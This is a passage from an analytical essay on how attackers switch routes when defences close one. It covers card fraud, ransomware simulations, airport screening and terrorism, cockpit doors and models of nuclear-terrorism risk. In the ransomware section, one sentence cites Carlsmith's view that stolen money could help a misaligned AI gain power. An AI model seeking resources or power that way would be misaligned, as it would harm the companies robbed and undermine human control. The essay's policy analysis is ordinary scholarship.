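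Not all of that increase was substitution, because some victims take years to discover an investment scam, and the rise in 2025 was several times larger than the fall in diverted payments. But like verified software, the name check doesn't protect people once someone persuades them to act against their own interests.

### The American change

The United States adopted chips about ten years after Britain. In 2012, the US accounted for 47.3% of the world's card fraud losses but only 23.5% of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Global Card Fraud Rises 14% In 2012*. Relative to transactions, its losses were therefore about three times those in the rest of the world. In October 2015, the card networks changed who pays for counterfeit fraud in shops. If only the bank or only the merchant had adopted chips, the other now bore the loss.

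This gave both sides a reason to close the route. Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that there had been little investment in preventing remote purchase fraud in Britain because many merchants shared its cost, whereas a few large banks paid for most fraud in shops. A known route can stay open for years if the people able to close it don't pay for the losses.

British figures are consistent with a large effect. Counterfeit losses on British cards fell by 90% between 2015 and 2021, after barely changing in the previous three years. But total losses abroad fell only from £188 million in 2015 to £175 million in 2018, since criminals can also use stolen details on foreign websites. Remote purchase losses rose by £108 million between 2015 and 2018, while counterfeit losses fell by only £29 million, so most of the rise had other causes.

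These figures cover only British cards, so they don't measure how much fraud on American cards moved online. The move may have been faster than in Britain, because criminals had fewer places to use copied cards: many countries still lacked chip terminals in 2005, when Britain was changing over, but fewer did by 2015. Most American banks let credit-card customers keep signing instead of entering a PIN, so the switch to chips did less to prevent the use of stolen cards than it had in Britain.

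### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) use British card fraud to illustrate their iterated weakest link model. The model extends the earlier calculation, in which the adversary tries only the best route, by letting the defender learn from each attack and respond.

In the model, each threat has a defence that would stop it. The defender ranks the threats by how much each would probably cost the attacker, but the true costs may differ. In each round, the defender chooses which defences to pay for. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest open threat, or does nothing if it would cost more than it brings in. An attack shows the defender which open threat was cheapest, and the defender can protect against it in the next round.

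In a small example, a successful attack earns the attacker 20 units and costs the defender 20. Each defence costs 5 units a round.

| Route | Cost to the attacker, as the defender expects | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shop tills | 8 | 8 |
| Cash machines abroad | 12 | 23 |
| Online purchases | 16 | 11 |
| Tampered card readers | 19 | 25 |

Suppose that the defender starts with no defences and closes each route after an attack on it. The game then runs as follows.

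| Round | Routes closed | What the attacker does | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Uses shop tills | 20 |
| 2 | Tills | Buys online | 25 |
| 3 | Tills and online | Gives up | 10 |
| 4 | Tills and online | Gives up | 10 |

The total cost is 65 units. Closing all four routes from the start would cost 80, the same as suffering all four attacks with no defences. A defender who closed the two routes that looked weakest, tills and cash machines abroad, and never changed the plan would do worst. The attacker would buy online in every round, so the defender would pay for both defences and all four attacks, or 120 units.

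A defender who doesn't know the true costs does best with a mixed plan. The defender is confident about the tills and can close them in advance, which limits the damage to one online attack and brings the total down to 55.

Böhme and Moore ran their model with 25 threats. The defender expects the cheapest threat to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the one before. Each attack costs the defender $25,000. If the defender knows the true costs, 11 defences are enough to stop all attacks. Under moderate uncertainty, a defender who can choose only once buys 12 defences, while one who can add more later starts with nine. The defender who can add more later suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 2.4% for the other, but earns a 53% return on security spending, compared with 31%.

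Under greater uncertainty, the defender who can choose only once buys no defences and suffers an attack in every round. Defences would cost more than they were likely to save, because the defender can't tell which are needed. The defender who can respond still buys seven defences at the start and suffers attacks in 15.7% of rounds.

Some defences require large initial payments that the defender can't recover (sunk costs), such as new terminals for every shop. Böhme and Moore find that, under moderate uncertainty, these costs make it worth buying more defences at the start, even for a defender who could add them later. One likely reason is that buying early gives more rounds of protection for the same initial payment.

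Waiting is therefore best when attacks do limited damage, unnecessary defences are expensive, and the defender can respond quickly. In the small example, closing only the tills in advance beats closing all four routes if an attack costs the defender less than 45 units. If an attack costs more than that, or if each defence costs 1 unit a round instead of 5, closing all four in advance is better.

### When the first loss is the last

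A catastrophe that destroys a society leaves nobody to fix the weakness. Suppose the first successful attack in the example takes 1,000 units from the defender and ends the game. A defender who closes only the tills loses everything in round 1, through online purchases, and has no chance to use what the attack revealed about the weakest route. Closing all four routes for 80 units is therefore clearly better.

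In Böhme and Moore's model, if true costs stay fixed, a defender who never adds defences is attacked in every round or in none. Attacks in 2.4% of rounds then mean that about 2.4% of such defenders are ever attacked. A defender who patches usually suffers each kind of attack only once, so attacks in 6.1% of rounds affect more than 6.1% of defenders who patch. If one attack is fatal, patching is therefore more likely to end in ruin, even though it has the better financial return.

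Testing can replace some of the lost experience. The red team that attacked DARPA's helicopter showed its designers where it was weak without an enemy crashing it. In the example, a test that revealed the true costs would let the defender close only the tills and online purchases, for 40 units instead of 80. But if there were a 5% chance that the test missed a usable route, the expected loss from that mistake would be 50 units, which is more than the 40 saved. Tests are therefore useful for finding more routes to close, but a test that finds no way through a suspected route is a poor reason to leave it open.

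Closing all four routes also works only if there is no fifth. A bank that overlooks a kind of fraud discovers it through its losses and can then guard against it. When a single loss would be final, defenders have to find every route beforehand, by thinking, testing or studying smaller attacks. Studying smaller attacks helps only if they use the same route as the fatal one, and a patient adversary has good reason to keep that route secret.

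### A minimum for every defender

Böhme and Moore look for the best strategy for a single defender and leave out the harm that one defender's weakness does to others. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers. Each round, every gang picks 100 companies at random and attacks those it can afford to attack and expects to profit from. Rich or well-protected companies cost more to attack.

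A company's security is its chance of stopping an attack, and spending 1% of its wealth every round keeps that chance at 28%. Each company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever gives the lowest expected loss for that round. Most do nothing, and in all 100 simulations the companies eventually lose all their wealth.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every company to spend a minimum share of its wealth on security each round. With a minimum of 1%, the companies still ended with nothing, though they spent most of their money on security instead of ransoms. With a minimum of 2%, their average chance of stopping an attack rose above 70% within about ten rounds. The gangs had not yet become rich, so they couldn't afford further attacks, and the companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth. Requiring companies to buy insurance made almost no difference.

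The required minimum did better than letting each company choose what was best for itself, because a gang that collects enough ransoms from weakly defended companies can later afford to attack a well-defended one. A company that saves money by neglecting its security may be acting rationally, but its ransom payments put other companies at risk.

The 2% figure itself is a poor guide to policy. Wealth in the main simulations never grows, so companies that spend 2% of their wealth each round have at most 36% left after 50 rounds. Companies without a minimum still had about half their wealth after 500 rounds. The minimum does better partly because the required spending ends when the simulation does, after 50 rounds without an attack. If the spending continued, it would eventually use up nearly all of the companies' wealth.

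In another set of simulations, wealth grew by 1% or more per round, and the companies became richer even though their security fell to zero. A round represents about a year, so this is a modest rate of growth. Hastings and Sethumadhavan draw no strong conclusions from these runs and don't claim their model is strictly realistic.

The explanation of how weak targets finance later attacks is more convincing than the exact threshold because it assumes only that attackers need money and can steal it. An adversary planning a catastrophe might raise money in the same way, and Carlsmith lists money among the things that could help a misaligned AI gain power. If only the most dangerous targets were protected, adversaries could still steal from the others. If every route to catastrophe were expensive, a minimum security standard for ordinary companies could make all of them harder by making money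 harder to steal, but it would not stop an adversary who already had the money, such as a hostile state.

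## Airport metal detectors and other kinds of attack

Terrorist attacks are harder to compare than losses from card fraud, which are all sums of money and can be added up. When American airlines began searching every passenger for weapons in January 1973, hijackings almost stopped, but kidnappings and some other terrorist attacks became more common. Economists concluded that terrorists had switched methods, and one of them was later reported to have found that each hijacking prevented was replaced by one attack of another kind. The evidence for that rate is weak. Even if the rate is right, screening may have made people safer or less safe, depending on how much harm the new attacks did.

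### The end of the hijacking wave

William Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, counted both successful and failed attempts to hijack airliners.

| Period | American aircraft | Other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–67 | 8 | 19 |
| 1968–72 | 124 | 174 |
| 1973–76 | 11 | 56 |

Until 1972, most hijackers of American aircraft wanted free transport to Cuba, some for political reasons and some to avoid prosecution. In late 1971, a man using the name D. B. Cooper instead collected $200,000 in ransom and parachuted out of the aircraft. Nobody has found him, but the seventeen others who tried the same thing all failed.

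The Federal Aviation Administration had already set up a task force in 1969, which combined a behavioural profile of likely hijackers with a metal detector (Reighard and Dailey, 1978, *Task force deterrence of air piracy*). At first, airlines screened only passengers who fitted the profile. Armed marshals joined some flights in late 1970. From 5 January 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage, and six weeks later the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers.

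Landes estimated how many hijackings screening prevented. He used data from before 1973 to work out how the number of hijackings depended on the risks hijackers faced, including capture, prison and long sentences. He then forecast how many there would have been from 1973 to late 1976 without compulsory screening if the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level of 81%. The forecasts ranged from 52 to 71. Only 11 hijackings took place, which implies that screening prevented 41 to 60, although his summary gives the upper figure as 67.

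Some people thought hijacking was a worldwide fad that would have faded anyway. Landes tested this by adding the number of foreign hijackings to his equations, which produced the lower forecasts. More crudely, if American hijackings had fallen in the same proportion as foreign ones, there would have been about 40, or 29 more than there were. This comparison probably understates the effect of American screening, because airports in other countries were installing metal detectors too.

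The treaty with Cuba also deserves some of the credit. Landes put the extra cost of screening at $194 million in 1974 dollars, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented. He got the highest figure by assuming that the treaty alone made capture more likely after 1972, in which case screening prevented only 21 hijackings. He thought this assumption gave the treaty too much credit, since by 1972 only a quarter of hijackers were trying to reach Cuba.

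On any of these estimates, screening greatly reduced hijacking. But Landes didn't examine whether people who gave up hijacking carried out other attacks instead.

### Modelling several kinds of attack together

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked for such a switch in quarterly figures on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. An attack is transnational if it involves more than one country, for example when the attackers and victims have different nationalities.

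They used vector autoregression, which has one equation for each kind of attack. Each equation predicts the number of attacks of that kind from the numbers of all kinds in earlier quarters. The model can therefore detect both substitutes, where one kind of attack tends to replace another, and complements, which tend to rise and fall together.

This kind of model tests a lasting policy, such as screening, by adding a variable that is 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterwards. The variable's coefficient estimates how much the policy raised or lowered the number of attacks of each kind, after allowing for the usual patterns. Enders and Sandler tested six policies, including metal detectors and stronger defences at American embassies.

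Researchers found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but there were more kidnappings, assassinations and barricade sieges, in which attackers hold hostages inside a building. In the long run, strengthening embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations, probably because officials could still be attacked whenever they left the building.

Attackers might also replace a hijacking with a kidnapping because both can bring ransom money, the release of prisoners and wide publicity, as Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) point out in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*. Their graph of transnational attacks shows hijackings falling sharply after January 1973, while other hostage-taking rose for about three years.

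Hijackings increased again between 1978 and 1981. Some hijackers had learned to get past the detectors with plastic guns, and others threatened to set fire to bottles of what they said was flammable liquid. Screening had made hijacking much harder for about five years, but it needed updating as hijackers found new methods.

### The claim of one-for-one substitution

*For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama news article by Lauren Bocchino, reports that Enders found kidnappings and other hostage-takings replaced hijackings in a "1-1 substitution". According to the article, metal detectors did not change the total number of terrorist incidents.

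The best check on this claim is a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*. They found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven met their criteria, which included evaluating a counterterrorism policy with at least moderate rigour. Five of the seven, including those by Landes and by Enders and Sandler, dealt with airport security.

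| Outcome after airport screening | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.3 | −8.8 to −3.1 |
| Other attacks | +6.8 | +3.7 to +9.8 |
| All findings together | −1.0 | −2.9 to +1.0 |

The period was a quarter in most of the studies. The first two figures nearly cancel, but this is not strong support for one-for-one substitution, because each is an average over many separate findings. If kidnappings, assassinations and sieges each rose by 6.8, the total increase would be 20.4, more than three times the fall in hijackings. Some of the other findings were also based on counts of attacks that caused deaths or injuries, which overlap with the counts of particular kinds of attack.

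The combined result doesn't show that the total stayed the same, either. Its confidence interval includes both a fall of almost three and a rise of one, and one of the studies used monthly instead of quarterly data. Lum and colleagues warn that their averages are only illustrative.

The five studies are also less independent than they appear. Landes used American aviation records and studied only hijackings. The other four relied mainly on versions of one chronology of terrorist events, compiled largely from news reports. Any change in how thoroughly journalists covered kidnappings would affect all four.

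Another difficulty is that the screening order and the treaty with Cuba both came in the first quarter of 1973, so quarterly data can't separate their effects. There were also other reasons for terrorism to grow at the time. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler mention that Palestinian groups gained recruits after German police killed hostage-takers at the 1972 Munich Olympics. Those recruits might have carried out more kidnappings even if airports had never installed metal detectors.

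The most serious problem is that the people who stopped hijacking may not be the people who started kidnapping. The data on transnational terrorism include domestic American flights that hijackers diverted to Cuba for political purposes, such as asylum. A hijacker who wanted to get to Cuba had no reason to kidnap a diplomat instead. If screening stopped twenty such hijackers while unrelated groups carried out twenty more kidnappings, the fall in hijackings would equal the rise in kidnappings even though nobody had switched.

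Organised groups probably still replaced some of the prevented hijackings with other kinds of attack, because they had reasons to take hostages and other means of doing it. The evidence falls well short of showing that they replaced every one.

Enders used the findings to argue that governments should reduce terrorists' money, weapons and recruits instead of protecting particular targets. Every kind of attack needs these, so they are shared steps in the terms used earlier. Freezing a group's bank account may therefore do more good than guarding one more building. But offensive measures can backfire. Lum and colleagues calculated an average short-run increase of 15.3 attacks per period after the United States bombed Libya in 1986. The raid may have angered people who would otherwise not have become involved.

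### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves elsewhere after someone protects a target. They have more evidence about it than terrorism researchers do, because ordinary crimes are far more common and many towns have tried similar measures.

A review covered 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations allowed 574 checks for displacement, which appeared in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell among targets that the measures were not meant to protect, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. It might happen because a burglar who sees new locks on one street assumes that the next street has them too.

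These percentages measure how often researchers saw displacement of any size, so 26% is not the share of prevented crimes that moved elsewhere. Where the review could compare amounts, the crime that moved was usually less than the crime prevented, so the measures still reduced crime overall.

This may apply less well to terrorism. Someone who steals from an unlocked car may do nothing if the car is locked, but a group that has trained for months to take hostages has already shown it will make an effort. The fall in incidents involving diplomats after 1973 could be diffusion, or it could have had a separate cause.

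Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. This is a better test of substitution than counting everyone's attacks, because these groups had used the route that screening made harder. They found a complex mix of displacement and diffusion across weapons, targets and methods of attack. Their data come from the Global Terrorism Database, which starts in 1970, so their baseline covers only about three years before screening became compulsory.

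### The number of attacks and their severity

Even if every prevented hijacking led to one other attack, the total harm could change. Suppose screening prevents 40 hijackings that would have killed an average of one person each, and 40 kidnappings replace them. Deaths fall from 40 to 20 if the kidnappings kill one person for every two attacks, but rise to 80 if they kill two people each.

The overall effect depends on how many new attacks occur for each one prevented and how much harm a new attack does relative to an old one. Total harm falls if the product of these two numbers is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. If a kidnapping does twice as much harm as a hijacking, for example, screening reduces harm only if it leads to fewer than one new kidnapping for every two hijackings it prevents.

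Bandyopadhyay and Sandler write that terrorists switched mainly to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s, but they don't say how large the difference was. If they are right, replacing each hijacking with a kidnapping would have increased the number of people killed or injured.

Attacks also cause harms other than casualties. A hijacked airliner might hold a hundred hostages, while many kidnappings have one victim. A comparison based on the number of people held captive could therefore favour screening even if one based on deaths did not.

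Substitution also raises the cost of each attack avoided. If half of the prevented hijackings were replaced by equally harmful attacks, Landes's figure would double, to between $6.5 million and $18.5 million. If all of them were, the extra $194 million spent on security would not have reduced the harm from terrorism at all. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website rates airport screening "promising", but the rating covers only its effect on hijackings.

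Averages from ordinary years can also miss a small chance of disaster. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) note in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* that as many people died in all transnational terrorist attacks between 1988 and 2000.

Suppose an ordinary hijacking kills one person and a kidnapping kills two, but one hijacking in a thousand kills 3,000. Hijackings then kill about four people on average, so replacing hijackings with kidnappings halves the expected deaths. A researcher with records of only 100 hijackings would probably see no disaster among them and conclude that the switch had doubled the deaths.

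This argument supports screening only if screening stops the hijackers who would cause a disaster. It failed to stop them in 2001, partly because the rules still allowed passengers to carry short knives. A defence that stops hijackers seeking asylum but not a trained group prevents many hijackings but reduces the risk of catastrophe very little.

Closing a route can also push attackers towards deadlier methods. In the University of Alabama's *Look for Reduction in Terrorist Attacks, but Expect More Deadly Incidents*, Enders says the share of transnational incidents with casualties rose from 20% in 1990 to more than 40% in 2000. He described this as a substitution towards fewer but deadlier attacks. If the number of incidents halved while that share doubled, the number of attacks with casualties would stay the same.

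A shift in who was attacking, rather than better defences, could explain that change. Gaibulloev and Sandler point out that religious extremist groups became much more important during the 1990s, and that these groups wanted to kill as many people as possible, while most left-wing groups had tried to limit casualties. The figures could therefore have changed even if no group switched methods.

### Locked cockpit doors

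After the 2001 attacks, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers away from the controls. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited until the captain left the cockpit, locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The door had a keypad with an emergency code, in case the pilots became unconscious. But someone in the cockpit could block the code, because a hijacker might force a crew member to reveal it. The captain tried to break in and failed. The features designed to protect the pilots from passengers had kept out everyone who might have stopped the co-pilot.

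The door made a different route more likely to succeed. This differs from substitution, because the co-pilot was not a hijacker looking for another way in. The earlier calculations assumed that closing one route leaves the chances of success on the others unchanged, which is not true here. Judging such a defence requires subtracting the risk it adds from the risk it removes.

The doors may still save lives overall. The 2001 attacks killed about 20 times as many people as the Germanwings crash, so preventing one attack on that scale would outweigh several such crashes. But nobody knows how many hijackings the doors have prevented, because passengers who remember 2001 are also more likely to fight back.

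Many airlines responded to the crash by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, as US airlines already did. A flight attendant can open the door for a locked-out captain, unless the remaining pilot overpowers the attendant first. Some European airlines later dropped the rule.

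## Nuclear terrorism: guarding the material every route needs

Every way of setting off a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. A group that wants to do this therefore has fewer alternatives than a hijacker who couldn't get a gun past a metal detector but could still take hostages elsewhere. Terrorists almost certainly can't produce fissile material themselves, and governments keep it at a limited number of sites, so guarding those sites makes nearly every route harder. How much this reduces the risk depends on how secure the worst-guarded site is and how likely an attack was to begin with. Published estimates of the chance that a single attempt succeeds differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

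### Twenty barriers in a row

In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2010, the political scientist John Mueller argues that a terrorist group is very unlikely to carry out a nuclear attack. The group would have to obtain fissile material, get it away safely, build a weapon in secret, move the weapon to its target and set it off. Mueller counts 20 barriers in this process, and failure at any one of them ends the plot.

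If the group has a 50% chance of clearing each barrier, its chance of clearing all 20 is 0.5 to the 20th power, or slightly less than one in a million. Mueller thinks 50% is generous to the terrorists. If the chance at each barrier is one in three, which he considers somewhat more realistic, the chance of clearing all 20 falls to about one in 3.5 billion.

These figures are for the route he finds most plausible, in which the group makes its own weapon from stolen material. He thinks a state is unlikely to hand over a finished weapon, because others might trace it back to the state or the group might use it in a way the state didn't want. He finds little sign that al-Qaeda made a serious effort to build a weapon, and suggests that terrorists have looked into building one and found it hopeless. He argues that when the odds are this low, governments might reasonably accept the risk, as they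 accept the risk that a friendly nuclear power will attack them.

The result depends heavily on the group's chance of getting past each barrier, which nobody has measured. If that chance is 80%, the group's overall chance is 1.2%, and if it is 90%, the overall chance is 12%. Raising the chance per barrier from 50% to 80% multiplies the overall chance by about 12,000, yet few people could say with confidence which figure is closer for an unknown group.

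### Many imperfect defences

Michael A. Levi (2007), in *On Nuclear Terrorism*, also treats a plot as a chain, but he uses the chain to argue for more defences. As William Potter explains in his review, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, the terrorists have to succeed at every stage, so the defence needs to stop them at only one. A measure that would be nearly useless by itself can therefore be worth having as one of several.

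Suppose a plot has four stages and the group has an 80% chance of completing each, so the plot succeeds 41% of the time. If a modest defence at each stage lowers those chances to 60%, the plot succeeds 13% of the time. Each defence alone would cut the plot's chance of success by a quarter, while all four together cut it by more than two-thirds.

Levi also expects imperfect defences to deter some groups from trying at all. Several analysts have found that terrorist organisations, including al-Qaeda, tend to plan cautiously, and that their members will risk their lives but not in an operation they expect to fail. To show that even leaky borders can stop smuggled goods, Levi cites official American estimates that cocaine leaving South America for the United States had a 35% to 70% chance of arriving. A drug smuggler can accept those odds because there will be other shipments, but a group with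 one small, irreplaceable supply of fissile material might not.

The comparison with cocaine shows that imperfect border controls can still matter. It probably overstates how well they would work against nuclear material, though, because cocaine travels in bulk and the authorities have had decades of practice at finding it. Deterrence also depends on the group, since one that cares less about failure will be harder to discourage.

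Some defences can make matters worse. Levi considers having the authorities buy up material on the black market so that terrorists can't afford it, but the higher demand might draw more thieves into the trade. He prefers sting operations against buyers, which make a purchase riskier without rewarding anyone for stealing. Potter finds Levi's approach sensible but says Levi doesn't define the realistic threats he wants governments to concentrate on.

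### Bunn's estimate

Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, gives an example with a far higher risk than Mueller's. An attempt in his model has three stages: the group acquires a weapon or the material for one, turns it into a working weapon, and then delivers and detonates it. Each attempt uses one of four possible sources for the weapon or material.

| Source | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
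|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All sources | 100% | | 20% |

The products add up to a 20% chance of acquisition. Bunn puts the chance of then producing a working weapon at 40% and the chance of delivering and detonating it at 70%, so the chance that an attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is

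0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 5.6%.

He assumes that two groups in the world are capable of trying and that each has a 30% chance of doing so in any year. This gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year, or six in ten years. By the union formula, the ten-year risk is

1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ = 29%.

Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss over the decade is about $1.17 trillion. He calls his inputs one plausible set and invites readers to try their own. Informed estimates at the time put the chance of an attack within ten years anywhere from 1% to 50%.

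He acknowledges that some of his inputs may be too high. He knew of only three to six attempts to acquire a weapon or material in the previous 15 years. If there were no others, each group's chance of trying would be 10–20% a year instead of 30%, and the ten-year risk would be 11–21%. He chose the higher figure to allow for undetected attempts. He also found no confirmed case of terrorists asking a state for a weapon, or of outsiders attacking a nuclear site and clearly aiming to steal material.

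A post on Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, described Bunn's calculation of just over 3% a year as plausible. Its author thought the risk was about 2% a year, because fissile material is so hard to get, and rejected a claim that it was 20%, which would make an attack nearly certain within two decades.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Bunn's estimate of the chance that an attempt succeeds, 5.6%, is nearly 60,000 times Mueller's, and this gap doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Over six attempts, the chance of at least one success is 29% using Bunn's estimate and about six in a million using Mueller's.

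Second chances within an attempt make much more difference. Mueller gives the plotters one try at each barrier. If they had two independent tries at each, with a 50% chance every time, they would clear a barrier 75% of the time and all 20 barriers in one of every 315 plots. With three tries, they would clear all 20 in 6.9% of plots, which is more than Bunn's figure. The odds therefore depend on how many failures a plot can survive. A failed purchase might cost the group only money, but an arrest or an informer could end the plot. Mueller's arithmetic suits barriers where one failure ends the plot, and he seems to treat every barrier that way.

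Correlation between barriers also raises the chance of success. A group that has cleared ten barriers is probably more capable than most, so it should have a better-than-average chance at the eleventh. Suppose that one group in a hundred has a 90% chance at each barrier and the other 99 have 50%. The average chance at the first barrier is still about 50%, but the average chance of clearing all 20 is 0.12%, more than a thousand times Mueller's figure, and nearly all of that risk comes from the one capable group. Bunn's three broad stages are less likely to understate the risk in this way, because he asks how likely a group is to build a weapon once it has the material.

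In Bunn's model, a group tries only one of four sources, so its overall chance of acquiring material is an average across the sources, not a sum. Bunn also writes that terrorists will presumably pick the method they think most likely to work. His figures don't quite fit this, because 70% of attempts use a source less promising than an insider. If every attempt used an insider, the ten-year risk would be 41%. If a group could try all four sources independently, it would acquire material 57% of the time instead of 20%.

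A group would need an 87% chance of getting past each of 20 barriers to match Bunn's 5.6% chance of overall success. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a capable group has an even chance of getting past a typical barrier or usually gets past it.

No terrorist group has set off a nuclear weapon in the two decades since Bunn published his model. At his rate of 3.4% a year, the chance of 20 years without an attack was 50%, and at Mueller's rate it was almost 100%. Someone who found the two rates equally believable in 2006 should now favour Mueller's by two to one. This modest shift assumes the risk stayed constant, but governments spent much of the period improving security.

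Prevention can be justified even if the risk is far below Bunn's 29%. He points out that a 1% risk over ten years would mean an expected loss of $40 billion, or $4 billion a year. At Mueller's odds, six attempts would bring an expected loss of only about $23 million a decade, and expensive new defences would be hard to justify. Anyone whose estimate lies between these still has to decide which stage of the chain to defend.

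### Why the material comes before the border

In Bunn's formula, acquiring, building and delivering are steps that every route shares, so halving the chance of success at any one of them halves the risk per attempt. The steps are equivalent in the formula, so the reason to focus on one rather than another is that some are much easier to defend.

Before nuclear material is stolen, governments have a great advantage because they know where it is. Once it has left the site, it could be anywhere, and police and intelligence agencies would have to look for people who are trying to hide. Bunn notes that the work of building a weapon could be small in scale and hard to notice.

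Borders are a worse place to stop the material because there are so many ways to cross them. Suppose a country has 100 crossings and installs perfect detectors at 90 of them. A smuggler who picks a crossing at random has a 90% chance of being caught, but one who knows where the detectors are can avoid them all. Real detectors are also far from perfect, since the material's radiation is weak, and long stretches of border have no official crossing. Bunn compares inspection at the American border to a football team defending at its own goal line, except that this line is thousands of kilometres long.

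He still supports detectors at important crossings, because they might push smugglers onto riskier routes, which is the substitution cost again. If the unmonitored routes involve difficult terrain or dealings with criminals who might betray the smuggler, the detectors help even if they detect nothing. Levi's case for imperfect border defences rests on the same effect, and he too puts security at the source first. He adds that good security there makes the later defences work better, for instance because guards who report a theft at once alert border officials to look for the stolen material.

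The figures in Bunn's example also show why closing one or two of the sources would not be enough. In the calculation below, a closed source never works, and the groups that would have used it either fail or turn to the best source still open.

| Sources closed | Ten-year risk if nobody switches | Ten-year risk if groups switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% |
| Insider theft | 17% | 25% |
| All theft | 11% | 25% |
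| All theft and the black market | 2% | 8% |

Most of the material for sale on the black market has to be stolen first. If the market were independent of theft and groups switched to it, closing every kind of theft would hardly help. Because the market depends on theft, better security at the sites closes three of the four sources, though it closes the market only gradually, since some thefts may already have taken place unnoticed. Bunn thinks material already stolen is a small but not negligible part of the problem.

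Guards can't stop the fourth source, a government giving away its own material, so the risk in the last row doesn't fall to zero. The defence against it is deterrence and diplomacy. Bunn thinks governments would rarely give material away, because they would lose control of the weapon and could expect devastating retaliation if investigators traced it to them.

### The worst-guarded site

Every group needs to obtain nuclear material, but the material can come from different sites, so securing some sites still leaves others open to theft. Bunn concludes that the weakest sites and transport links account for most of the risk of theft, because thieves are more likely to choose them and more likely to succeed there.

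Suppose ten sites hold material and a thief would succeed at any of them 20% of the time. Upgrading nine sites lowers the chance at each of those to 1%. A thief who chooses a site at random now succeeds 2.9% of the time, but one who knows which site was left out still succeeds 20% of the time. Upgrading the tenth site lowers the informed thief's chance to 1%, a larger drop than the first nine upgrades together produced for the random thief.

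Real thieves are probably somewhere in between. Bunn says they face substantial uncertainty about how well a site can defend itself, especially against insiders, because outsiders can't easily see how the guards watch insiders. This uncertainty gives the weakest site some protection, but a defender can't count on it.

Sites in the same country tend to have similar security, because each does roughly what national rules require and no binding rules apply worldwide. A few countries with lax rules can therefore account for most of the danger. They may also have little reason to improve, because a government that doesn't expect to be the target gains little from guarding its own material. British banks and merchants likewise had limited reason to prevent fraud that someone else paid for.

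The same fence and number of guards offer less protection in a country where terrorists operate freely. Attackers may also respond to better defences by recruiting more people and planning more carefully, instead of looking for a weaker site, and Bunn says nobody knows how far they could go in doing so.

Even so, in his example, moderate upgrades cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%. They halve the success rate of both kinds of theft and reduce that of black-market purchases by 40%. Groups also make 20% fewer attempts because their prospects are worse. Without that drop in attempts, the risk would still fall to 17%, so most of the benefit comes from making attempts fail more often. The success rates would not halve, however, unless the upgrades reached the weakest sites.

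Removing all the material from a site is better still, because it leaves nothing there to steal and lets a country concentrate its guards on fewer sites. The number of sites matters more than the quantity at each because, as Bunn points out, a site with enough material for a thousand weapons poses little more risk of theft than one with enough for ten.

### Progress and setbacks

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has tracked this work since 2012, when it counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of material that could be used in weapons. NTI (2023) counted 22. Ten countries had dropped below that threshold, which left thieves fewer places to look for a significant amount.

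The decline then stopped. The latest index, published in September (NTI 2026), again ranks 22 countries, according to *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026), a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. The United States scored 66 out of 100 for security, down ten points from the previous edition, the largest fall for any country since the index began. Russia fell seven points to 47. North Korea came last with 25, and Iran was second to last with 31.

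These scores measure rules and institutions, not the chance of a theft. NTI attributes the American fall mainly to the weaker political independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the country's civilian nuclear regulator, which also lost about a tenth of its staff. The lower score doesn't show that any site became easier to enter, although a weaker regulator might be slower to notice if one did. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*, which accompanied the 2023 edition, had already reported that the median score of countries with material fell for the first time, by 2.5 points.

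Removal continues on a small scale. In May 2026, Venezuela's last highly enriched uranium, 13.5 kilograms from a closed research reactor, reached the United States, according to Asianet Newsable's *US successfully removes all highly enriched uranium from Venezuela*. The shipment left less than six weeks after experts first inspected the site, and dpa-AFX's *US Removes Highly Enriched Uranium From Venezuela's Closed Reactor* (2026) reports that the original plan would have taken more than two years longer. Since 1996, the American agency in charge and its predecessors have removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kilograms of material from dozens of countries.

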